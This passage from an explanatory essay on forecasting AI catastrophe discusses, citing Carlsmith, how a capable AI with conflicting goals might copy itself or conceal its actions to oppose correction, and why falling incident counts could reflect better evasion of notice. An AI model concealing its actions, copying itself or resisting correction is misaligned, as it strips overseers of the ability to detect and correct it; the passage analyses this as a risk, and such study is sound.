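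The most fundamental difference may be that an AI system could oppose the recovery. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. Similarly, longer battery life in a blackout gives repair crews more time without causing new faults in the grid. A capable AI system with conflicting goals might use any extra time to copy itself or conceal its actions, so extending the deadline could help less than a recovery curve predicts.

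A fall in the number of AI incidents is harder to interpret than a fall in the number of power outages, because it could mean either that AI had become safer or that it had become better at avoiding notice. Carlsmith expects that systems which predict consequences more accurately will, other things being equal, do fewer things that lead people to detect and correct them. He adds that people may also get better at detecting bad behaviour.

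Many forecasts of AI catastrophe are holistic judgements. The forecaster considers everything they know and gives one probability, with no separate figure for correction. They can allow for reactions that a fixed chain of factors might omit, such as governments intervening once the damage became obvious, but nobody else can change the assumed response time and recalculate.

A forecaster could supply most of the missing information by also estimating the probability of catastrophe if people had one month between the first clear warning and the loss of control, and the probability if they had a year. If the two were nearly equal, the forecast would not depend much on response time, perhaps because the forecaster expects people to fail even with a year or to succeed within a month. If the one-month probability were several times the one-year probability, evidence about how fast people detect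 and stop AI failures should change the forecast a lot.
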